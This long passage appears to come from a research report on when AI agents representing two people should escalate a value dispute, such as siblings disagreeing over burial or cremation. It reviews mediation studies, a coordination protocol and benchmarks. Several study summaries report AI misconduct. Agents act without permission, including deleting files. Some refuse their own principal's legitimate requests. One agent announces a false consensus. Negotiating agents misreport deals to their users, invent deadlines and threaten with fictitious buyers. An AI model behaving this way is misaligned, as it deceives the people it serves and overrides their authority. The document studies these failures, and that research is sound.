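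Goldberg also found that mines used arbitration too often and that the same issues kept coming back. He proposed that an experienced arbitrator first mediate and, if that failed, give an opinion on how arbitration would probably end. The same person could not then arbitrate the case. In the siblings' dispute, Mara might tell a mediator in confidence that she would accept cremation under a public-health order, but she would be less open with someone who could later rule against her. If one AI program mediates and another arbitrates, they should not share records.

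Some company and union representatives with a strong sense of right and wrong preferred arbitration, because mediation emphasised compromise. Mara might prefer it too, because if an arbiter ordered a cremation, she would lose without having agreed to what her religion forbids. But she would have accepted an arbiter who might order one, and her religion may not allow that either. Westbrook argues that advisers should choose a procedure by talking with clients about their values, instead of always starting with interests. Mara's agent should likewise ask her which procedures she would accept.

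### How a protocol could organise the handover

In MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose for agents with different principals, the agents exchange standard messages through a shared program called the coordinator. For the siblings, it would work as follows:

1. Each agent declares what it plans to do before doing it, including the goal, what the plan affects, its priority and how long the declaration lasts. Mara's agent declares a burial and Tom's a cremation.
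2. The coordinator compares the declarations. If they overlap, it sends both agents a report giving the type of conflict, its severity and who is involved.
3. Each agent marks the conflict as seen, accepted or disputed, and can explain its position.
4. At this stage, only a participant with the role of owner, or an arbiter, may resolve the conflict.
5. If they don't resolve it, an agent can escalate it to a designated decision-maker. From then on, only that decision-maker or an arbiter may resolve it, and the coordinator rejects a ruling from anyone else.
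6. If nobody has resolved it when the time limit expires, the coordinator freezes the disputed matter. It blocks further changes to that matter, but the conflict stays open and other work can continue.

The agents must also decide at the outset whether to act first and report afterwards or to wait for authorisation, and only waiting is suitable for a cremation.

The report has eight categories of conflict: overlapping plans, simultaneous changes, incompatible goals, contradictory assumptions, a breach of policy, a dispute over authority, damage to something another plan depends on, and competition for a resource. None is specifically for disagreements over principles, though developers can add categories. "Incompatible goals" would cover both the cremation dispute and one between two agents that want different caterers, so a reader would not know from the label alone to avoid bargaining.

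The coordinator could also miss the conflict. The current version finds overlaps by comparing the resources each agent lists. If Mara's agent listed a burial plot and Tom's listed a slot at the crematorium, the lists would have nothing in common. The coordinator would detect the conflict only if both agents also listed the body of Mara and Tom's father.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated escalation with three agents running on Anthropic's Claude. Two disagreed about an overlap between their plans, one escalated the dispute, and the third, instructed to act as judge, issued a binding ruling. This shows that the messages work, but no person had to understand the dispute or live with the result. In another demonstration, agents for a father, mother and child planned a five-day holiday and compromised on a guesthouse one night and camping the next. The siblings can't divide the decision about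 their father's body this way.

The researchers also timed three agents reviewing a software change. The review took 132 seconds when the agents worked one after another and 27 seconds with MPAC. The time lost to coordination fell from 69 seconds to 3, while the time the agents spent on their decisions stayed about the same. The researchers ran each version only once and did not measure whether people made good decisions when a dispute reached them. Saving a minute or two would also make little difference if Mara took three hours to reply.

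### What the siblings should read

A conflict report written for software would not help Mara and Tom much. They need a message that contains:

- the question in neutral words
- what they have already agreed
- each side's reasons
- the options
- the deadline
- what happens if nobody answers

Both siblings should receive the same text, so that neither agent can present the dispute in its own principal's favour. Suppose they accepted their father's solicitor as arbiter when they first set up their agents. The message could then read:

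> Mara and Tom, you need to decide whether your father will be buried or cremated. Your agents cannot decide this for you. You have agreed on a Saturday service, for which Mara will pay Tom 150 dollars, and on a plain wooden coffin. Neither agreement depends on this decision. Mara asks for a burial because her faith requires the body to be buried whole. Tom asks for a cremation because your father requested one in his letter and wanted his ashes scattered on the lake. You could choose a burial, perhaps in the cemetery overlooking the lake, or a cremation. If you want to consider another option, you can tell either agent, and both of you will receive the new list. You can also ask for a mediator at any time. The funeral home needs a decision signed by both of you by noon on Thursday to hold the service on Saturday. Without one, it will postpone the service and look after your father's body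 for up to seven more days, and it will not bury or cremate him during that time. If you still disagree when that time ends, the solicitor will decide, as you both agreed.

The wording of the first sentence could easily have favoured one sibling. "Will you respect your father's last wish?" favours Tom, and "Will you let his body be burned?" favours Mara. Each sibling should approve the sentence that gives their reason, and both should check the list of options before either answers.

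The message leaves out the cost. If a burial costs 6,000 dollars more, the siblings need to know, but a price next to each option could look like an attempt to buy Mara's consent. The agents could send the figures separately.

### What the other side may learn

The shared message should contain only what each principal has agreed to disclose. Mara's agent can also send her a private note that reminds her what she said earlier and lists questions to consider. Her exception for a public-health order belongs in that note, because Tom's agent might treat it as an opening for negotiation.

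An agent can also reveal what its human might accept by pausing to consult them. Mara's agent has to consult her only about payments between 150 and 300 dollars for the Saturday. Suppose it immediately accepts a request for 140 dollars and refuses one for 320, but takes an hour to answer a request for 200. Tom's agent can infer that Mara might pay 200. To avoid this, her agent could reply to every request at fixed times, whether or not it needs to consult her.

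### Who gains from waiting

A freeze stops both sides, but it may not be neutral, because one side may lose more from the delay. Mara's religion discourages a long wait before burial, so the seven days put more pressure on her than on Tom. He could refuse to talk and hope she gives way. If the default after seven days were a burial, the pressure would shift to him, and Mara would get what she wanted by doing nothing.

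Sending the case to an arbiter at the end gives people less to gain by staying silent, but only if neither side can predict the ruling. If everyone knows that the solicitor puts a dead person's wishes first, Tom has little reason to negotiate. So the siblings should choose the default and the arbiter together, ideally before they know which of them will benefit from delay.

The freeze should also cover as little as possible. MPAC rejects a new plan that falls entirely within a frozen matter but allows one that only partly overlaps it, with a warning.

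An agent can also escalate to put pressure on the other side. Suppose Mara values the attention each question takes at 20 dollars, and Tom's agent can make her answer five questions before it accepts 150 dollars for the Saturday. That deal would leave her the equivalent of 250 dollars worse off, so she would do better to pay 240 at once. Tom's agent would then have raised the price by 90 dollars through its ability to force questions on her.

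It could also present a dispute about money as one about principle, so that the dispute appears to need the siblings' personal attention. Illes cites research suggesting that people misrepresent what they are arguing about more often in disputes over resources than in disputes over values. People who want money have a reason to hide that motive, whereas people defending a value can strengthen their position by saying so.

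One remedy is to require an agent to consult its own principal before escalating. Tom would then have to spend his own time confirming that the question deserved Mara's. The siblings could also limit how many questions about dates and money each agent may send in a day. The limit should not apply to matters a principal has reserved, because reserving a matter such as cremation protects the principal only if agents can ask about it. Ury and colleagues recommend reviewing disputes after they end, and a record of past escalations would show whether one agent keeps sending questions that turn out to be trivial.

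### How mediators handle a clash of values

Once the siblings have the dispute, a mediator may help them discuss it. Illes and two colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators who had handled value conflicts between neighbours, divorced parents and coworkers, among others. Several warned against ordinary bargaining. One said that people who suspect the mediator wants them to give up part of their values will refuse to change their position. But some also avoided methods that explore each person's values in depth, because the parties might then hold to them more firmly. The researchers suggest that a mediator should address the values without dwelling on them and calm the parties down. Letting an argument escalate can break a deadlock in other disputes, but people in a value conflict are often upset already.

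Of the 19 cases the mediators described, six ended in a compromise and one in no agreement. In the other 12, the parties agreed on new rules of behaviour, although one of these outcomes was the mediator's prediction for a case still in progress. In one of the 12, a Dutch family had complained about noise from their Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. The Russian family agreed to give notice of visits and the Dutch family agreed to say when the noise bothered them, without either having to give up its view of what makes a good neighbour.

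The mediators chose which cases to describe, so these figures are not a success rate. This kind of agreement also works best when people have to keep living together. Mara and Tom could agree not to arrange anything for the body without telling each other. That might restore some trust, but they would still have to choose between burial and cremation.

Some mediators had success reminding parties of the cost of failure, such as lawyers' fees. This is surprising, since offers of money tend to anger people who hold a protected value. Illes suggests that some of the disputes may really have been about resources, or that the parties may have feared losing control of the result in court. Illes also suggests that the threat of these costs may have given people an excuse to yield without feeling that they had betrayed their values.

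The mediator's behaviour may matter as much as what the parties discuss. In *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman (2019) varied the mediator's approach and the way negotiators came to think positively about each other beforehand. A directive mediator, who steers the parties towards a solution, produced the best joint outcomes when the positive thinking was implicit. When it was explicit, there were signs that a facilitative mediator, who mainly helps the parties communicate, worked well. The conflicts arose from values but were over resources, so the results may not extend to a choice that can't be divided.

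### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have AI do some of this work is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other. Each member wrote a short opinion in private, and the system wrote statements meant to express what they had in common.

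The system used one language model to write many possible statements and a second to predict how each member would rank them. It then combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and kept the winners. The members ranked these statements themselves and criticised the overall winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new set.

To compare the system with people, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator, with instructions and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the stage at which members criticise a statement. In other groups, people preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time.

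Members' own opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, but it did rise in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general and not from AI.

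The system gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, endorsement was similarly high and agreement again increased, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

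Two siblings who disagree have no majority. If Mara and Tom rank two statements in opposite orders, a fair election ends in a tie. The system would do best with a statement they both like, such as "We want to honour our father", but the funeral home could not act on it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement could still help the siblings talk, as long as nobody treats their endorsement as consent to a cremation.

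Critics have questioned whether agreement was the right goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system confines people to writing and rating opinions in private. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was.

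The system's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), themselves accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that private mediation may fail to build the trust and empathy that can come from meeting in person. They also warn that the system could be unfair to people who struggle to put their views into words, because it would predict their rankings less accurately. If Tom wrote two blunt lines and Mara wrote a thoughtful page, the statement might suit Mara better than Tom.

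This kind of mediation still takes people's time, because participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops (*Habermolt*, 2026). Having language models simulate the siblings' conversation and send them the result would be quicker, but a simulated Mara might give way when the real one would not. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason for this concern.

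### AI mediators in a live conversation

Other systems take part while people talk. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations among charities. The second experiment compared two kinds of AI facilitator with no facilitator. Neither kind significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred having a facilitator, most often citing its inclusiveness, although measures of who took part showed no improvement.

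The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points without changing the overall level of agreement. A shift of that size may be tolerable in a budget, but the siblings' choice has only two main outcomes, so even a slight push could decide it, and they might trust the mediator more while being pushed.

AI help looks more promising when people need to pool facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, with some of the information known to only one member. An AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. It raised the share of groups in which every member chose the best candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. If Mara had found the deed to a burial plot and Tom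 had their father's letter, a similar facilitator might make sure that both siblings knew about both documents, but it could not tell them which should count for more.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a more heated argument, in which 164 people each played a seller whose customer, played by a language model, wanted a refund for a basketball shirt. The seller and customer had also posted hostile reviews of each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Someone walked away from 47.3 percent of disputes with the AI, 58.0 percent with a human and 54.2 percent with neither, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

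The AI did calm the sellers. Their messages expressed less negative emotion after it stepped in, but not after the human mediators did. A language model scored the emotions, and its anger scores matched people's judgements only moderately well. Calming the siblings would fit what the Dutch mediators recommended.

The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Trade-offs make sense in a refund dispute where each seller had divided 100 points among the issues. In the siblings' case, the AI could end up asking Mara whether she would accept a cremation in return for the Saturday and an apology. Before using such a mediator, Mara and Tom should tell it which matters they will not trade and that it may end the session without a deal.

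## Do today's models escalate at the right moments?

Most experiments on escalation involve one person and an agent that may be wrong about what that person wants. This setup is easier to study than a dispute between two principals because researchers can compare the agent's guess with a decision somebody has already made.

### Predicting a decision, then acting or asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the threshold formula, also tested how language models behave in practice, using eight models, two each from the GPT-5, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Their main experiments used records of four kinds of human decision: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

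In each test, the model first read a case and predicted what the person had decided. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Most cases came with a hint, for example that the lender had approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The hint indicated roughly how likely the prediction was to be right, so the researchers could see how much certainty the model needed before it acted alone.

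All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to above 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be right.

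The basic prompts didn't state any costs, so no threshold was right or wrong, but the formula shows what costs each one would suit. GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake cost about twice as much as a question, and Llama 4 Maverick, with a threshold of 92 percent, as if it cost about 12 times as much. Suppose Mara's agent ran on GPT-5-mini and was 60 percent sure which Saturday she wanted, and a mistake would cost 400 dollars. It would probably go ahead, at an expected cost of 160 dollars, even though asking her would cost only 20 dollars.

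A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91 percent, 38 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, so swapping one for the other could greatly change how often an agent asks, even with the same instructions.

The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They measured how often the model escalated without the hint, then found which stated accuracy had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 percent). This method is indirect, since a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt.

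GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some types of loan application, and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. An agent with these errors would ask needless questions about those loan applications and too few about those comments.

### Prompting and training a model to ask

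In another experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set the cost of a mistake at four times the cost of escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75 percent. They then measured how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating, with and without being told the costs and with more or less reasoning before answering:

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
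| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly improved unless it was both given the costs and allowed to reason about them. Even then, it made the wrong choice in about a fifth of cases.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from escalating. The model then chose correctly in 98 to 100 percent of cases, including cases about films, which were not in its training examples.

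Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up a figure for how accurate its predictions were, usually between 75 and 85 percent. When a mistake counted as 50 times as bad as asking a question, the invented figure rarely affected the choice. When a mistake counted as only four times as bad, the model chose correctly in 48 to 68 percent of cases. It had learned the rule without learning how reliable its predictions were. Mara's agent would have the same problem, because nobody has measured how often it guesses her wishes correctly.

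*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack information. Leading models completed 75 to 89 percent of its tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for missing details. Training that penalised asking needless questions and failing to ask necessary ones improved both the questions and the completed work of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Models can therefore learn to ask for missing facts, but an agent may still need permission even when it has all the facts.

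### Moral dilemmas with opposite results

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took their driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. Content filters blocked the two OpenAI models, leaving six. Those six escalated in 68 to 100 percent of cases, and removing the hint made little difference for most of them. The researchers interpret this as appropriate uncertainty.

The models' ordinary caution may explain much of the result. These are the figures with the hint:

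| Model | Usual threshold | Correct predictions | Dilemmas escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 70.4% | 93.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 70.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 65.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | 65.1% | 96.5% |

Five of the six models predicted people's choices with accuracy below their usual threshold, so they would probably have escalated most hotel bookings of similar difficulty too. Only Qwen3.5-9B escalated most of the dilemmas despite accuracy above its usual threshold. This is the best evidence in these figures that a moral subject made a model more cautious, but it comes from one small model.

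In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When they had to choose a patient, people went against the majority in 17 percent of their answers, while the models compared with them did so in 0.2 to 6 percent.

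The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but far less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

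Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, so differences between cautious and decisive models can't fully explain the contrast. One likely reason is that the extra options do different things. A coin flip decides who gets the kidney without involving a human. "I need more information" is closer to escalation, but it doesn't offer anybody to ask. In the driverless-car test, escalating passed the question to a human whose preference counted as the right answer. A model could reasonably decline to allocate a kidney by coin flip and still let a person choose.

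How the researchers offered the option may also matter. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked the model whether to act or escalate as a separate question, after it had made its prediction. In the kidney study, the coin was listed third, after two definite answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also asked the model to predict somebody else's choice, while the kidney study asked models to make their own. A model can be unsure of such a prediction even when it is quite sure of its own recommendation.

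Neither study varied these features one at a time. A better test would give the same models three versions of the same kidney cases: one with a coin flip, one with a doctor to ask as a third option, and one with a separate question about whether to ask the doctor. Until someone runs that test, developers would do well to make escalation a separate step. After Mara's agent has worked out which arrangement it favours, the software should ask the agent whether it has her permission to carry it out.

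Training made models express indecision, but mostly at the wrong times. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen a coin flip. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, and all did afterwards. But more than 60 percent of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had not. An agent trained this way could escalate about as often as a person would, but in the wrong cases.

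### Asking less when there is work to do

Newer models have the same difficulty. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario included a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file when the user had asked for a tidy downloads folder. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

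Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios. Individual models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where most would have acted. The students often disagreed with each other, so these figures measure disagreement with a small group's opinion rather than a true error rate.

Pochampally also gave the models some of the scenarios in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting by 4 points and that of the open model GPT-OSS-20B by 52.5 points. This makes it more plausible that the form of the question explains part of the contrast between the driverless-car and kidney results.

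The most worrying result was that all ten models asked less often when they did the tasks themselves with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of cases as a judge and 4.2 percent as an agent, although it could have asked at any time. The tool version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and Pochampally can't say which difference caused the drop. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also showed models a finished prediction and asked whether to act on it, so their escalation rates may overstate how often the same models would ask during real work.

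Models did much better when a written policy determined the answer. The three that Pochampally tested this way averaged at least 97 percent correct across cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. The policies were simple and the cases artificial, but the result is a reason to put Mara's ban on cremation in her agent's mandate instead of relying on the agent to notice that it should ask.

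The agent must also ask a question that its principal can answer clearly. After a simple request for permission, the models acted on the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" 97.5 percent of the time. After a question about timing, they acted on the same reply only a third of the time. If Mara's agent asks, "Should I book the Saturday now or wait for your cousins?", a "yes" won't show which option she prefers.

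### Acting or waiting when the right choice is unclear

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, behave consistently when two courses of action are defensible. In one scenario, an agent monitors a chemical plant with a growing leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would contain the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The agent can act immediately or wait.

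In one of the other two scenarios, the agent must decide whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the other, it must decide whether to answer a question about a privacy policy or only provide a link. Holding back in these cases is less like escalation, because it mostly means declining to act.

The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and gave each version five levels of stakes, ranging, for example, from a contained leak to one that threatened a school. They ran every combination 100 times per model. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action 99 percentage points more often with one wording than with another. For eight of the nine models, the rate differed between wordings by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

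Some models also gave different answers to identical prompts. Libert and colleagues measure this with a decisiveness score of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs in which the model takes the action. The score is 1 if the model does the same thing in every run and 0 if it takes the action in half of them. A model that discloses the policy in 70 percent of runs scores 0.16. Six of the nine models scored below 0.2 in the privacy scenario.

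A model scores as high for consistently waiting as for consistently acting, so the test doesn't show when it should have asked. But the test does catch some mistakes, because an agent that waits under one wording and acts under another has treated the same facts in opposite ways. If Mara's agent did this, whether it consulted her could depend on how Tom's agent phrased a proposal.

A firm principle can also make an agent too rigid. In some versions of the privacy scenario, everyone agreed on what the agent should do. The legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on disclosing the details. An agent this rigid could keep defending a value after its own principal had chosen to concede it.

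### Several people and one agent

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests 26 models that serve several people at once. In one task, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give conflicting instructions, and the agent must decide which to follow. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for selecting the right instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. Carrying out the instructions was harder, especially when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2 percent when instructions were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted.

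A scheduling task comes closer to testing when agents ask. The agent must find a time that suits everyone, but the participants don't state all their constraints at first, so it has to ask for the rest. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4 percent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* reports that Llama 3 70B, an older model, often set a time before asking everyone. In one case it announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time didn't work.

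The agents also had to guard confidential information while users pressed them for it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds, so passing a single test doesn't mean an agent will keep a secret through a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol protected almost everything but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) improved results on the same benchmark by enforcing permissions and authority through fixed rules outside the model.

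Li and Shi tested whether 13 models stayed loyal to one principal in 36 conversations where another party flattered or pressured them. They used three sets of instructions and repeated the whole test five times. A model failed if it revealed a secret, gave up its principal's position or refused a legitimate request. Nine models failed in less than 20 percent of the conversations. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 percent, mostly because they refused requests they should have carried out.

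One set of instructions told the agent to treat the other party as a hostile stranger. In a separate test, this led the agent to refuse its own principal's requests in 9 of 12 cases. Labelling each message to show whom the agent was addressing reduced the refusals to 3. An agent that escalates also needs to know whom it is addressing, or it may be as guarded with Mara as it is with Tom's agent.

The benchmark doesn't score whether agents consult their principals at the right time, but in the used-car example the agent does so too late. It accepts the buyer's offer and only then says it will check with the seller. By that point, the buyer knows the agent is willing to go below the seller's minimum.

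### Is any of this a value disagreement between two principals?

None of these tests involves one. Each includes part of the siblings' situation and leaves out something essential:

| Test | What is in conflict | What the siblings' case adds |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car dilemmas | Moral considerations on which survey respondents differ | The model predicts one person's choice, whereas the agents answer to two people |
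| Kidney allocation | Moral considerations on which people differ | The model acts for nobody, so it has no principal to consult |
| DelegationBench | Getting a task done and staying within one user's permission | A second person whose consent also matters |
| Leak, upgrade and privacy scenarios | An organisation's instructions and another person's interests or wishes | Two principals with equal authority |
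| Multi-user tests | Several principals' instructions, secrets or schedules | No ranking or shared timetable can produce the right answer |
| Principal loyalty | A principal's interests and an outsider's, mostly over money or privacy | The other side is also defending a principle |

The leak scenario is the closest to a value disagreement, because the agent must weigh preventing harm against respecting somebody's authority. The conflicting instructions in the multi-user tests come from more than one person, as in a value disagreement, but the dispute is of a different kind. If Mara were Tom's manager, her rank might settle whose report to write first, but it wouldn't settle what happens to their father's body.

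A direct test would have two agents each represent one of two people with equal authority but opposed principles. The agents could trade, decide the matter themselves or refer it to both people. The test would mix these cases with ordinary disputes over money, so that an agent couldn't score well by escalating everything. Researchers would also need to ask the people which decisions they had wanted to make themselves.

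### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Field data come mainly from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and finds that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports from Anthropic's chart that on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

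This suggests that the agent responds to difficulty, but not that it asks the right questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features may affect how often it asks. When the agent stopped, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases), and only 11 percent of the time to seek approval for an action.

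Users also approve fewer steps in advance as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That suits programming, where people can usually test and reverse a change, but Mara couldn't supervise a cremation this way. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, so the data contain few decisions like hers.

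Other agents ask for help too often. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments with agents built on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools, memory and ways to communicate. The agents readily asked their operators for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own, though faults in the software's scheduling may have contributed. Together with the Claude Code data, this suggests that how often an agent asks depends on both the model and the software around it.

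The software also determines whether a person can step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found six that could be triggered by an event such as a new email and complete a task with no human involvement. With five products, users could not easily redirect the agent until it had finished. If Mara used one of these, she would have to set any approval requirements before the agent started, because she might not be able to later.

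## Does asking the humans improve the outcome?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded second-hand goods for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, and the employees could not intervene. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. The agents, with 100 dollars each to spend, then bargained with each other for a week without asking anyone for advice or approval. They closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

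Most participants were satisfied. The average fairness rating for individual deals was close to 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such an agent.

Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well their agents had bargained. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 participants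 who had Haiku in one of these two versions and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

In an Anthropic experiment where agents acted without consulting their users, one agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. A single question could have prevented this. Anthropic says in a footnote that leaving people out this way doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. It didn't run a version in which agents consulted people, so the experiment can't show how much asking would have helped.

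We also learn little about principles from trades in second-hand goods. The employees chose what to put up for sale, so they could keep anything they would never part with, whereas Mara and Tom can't exclude their father's body. So the employees had already decided what was tradable before the agents began, and that is the decision an agent is most likely to get wrong.

### The same negotiation with and without a user

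*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same negotiations with and without a user whom the agent can consult, which Project Deal did not do. The test, called PRESENT, has seven games, including splitting 100 dollars, agreeing on the price of a used car, and dividing food, water and firewood between two campers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, played each game 100 times in each condition, for a total of 11,200 runs.

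An agent with a user has to ask for its principal's preferences, which are otherwise in its instructions. The agent and user talk before the bargaining starts, the agent can consult the user on any turn, and no deal is final until the user consents. The user is a language model playing a person, and it sees its own conversation with the agent but not the one between the agents. The agent on the other side has no user.

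Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. They made more offers, conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games, and often opened with a more extreme demand. They gained 36 percent in a simple sale and 26 percent when splitting 100 dollars. They did not gain significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where a good result also depends on finding out what each side values most.

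When two agents haggle over a single price, whatever one side gains the other loses. If Mara's agent consulted her about the payment for the Saturday and Tom's agent didn't consult him, she might pay 150 dollars instead of 200. The siblings' combined gain would still be 200 dollars. If both agents consulted their principals, the advantage might cancel out.

The agents' misbehaviour towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent of games. In 14.3 percent of games, the agent misbehaved towards its own user, usually by misreporting the negotiation, but sometimes by claiming to have sent offers it hadn't sent or by inventing a deadline. A language model identified these cases, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human annotator's on 20 sample games.

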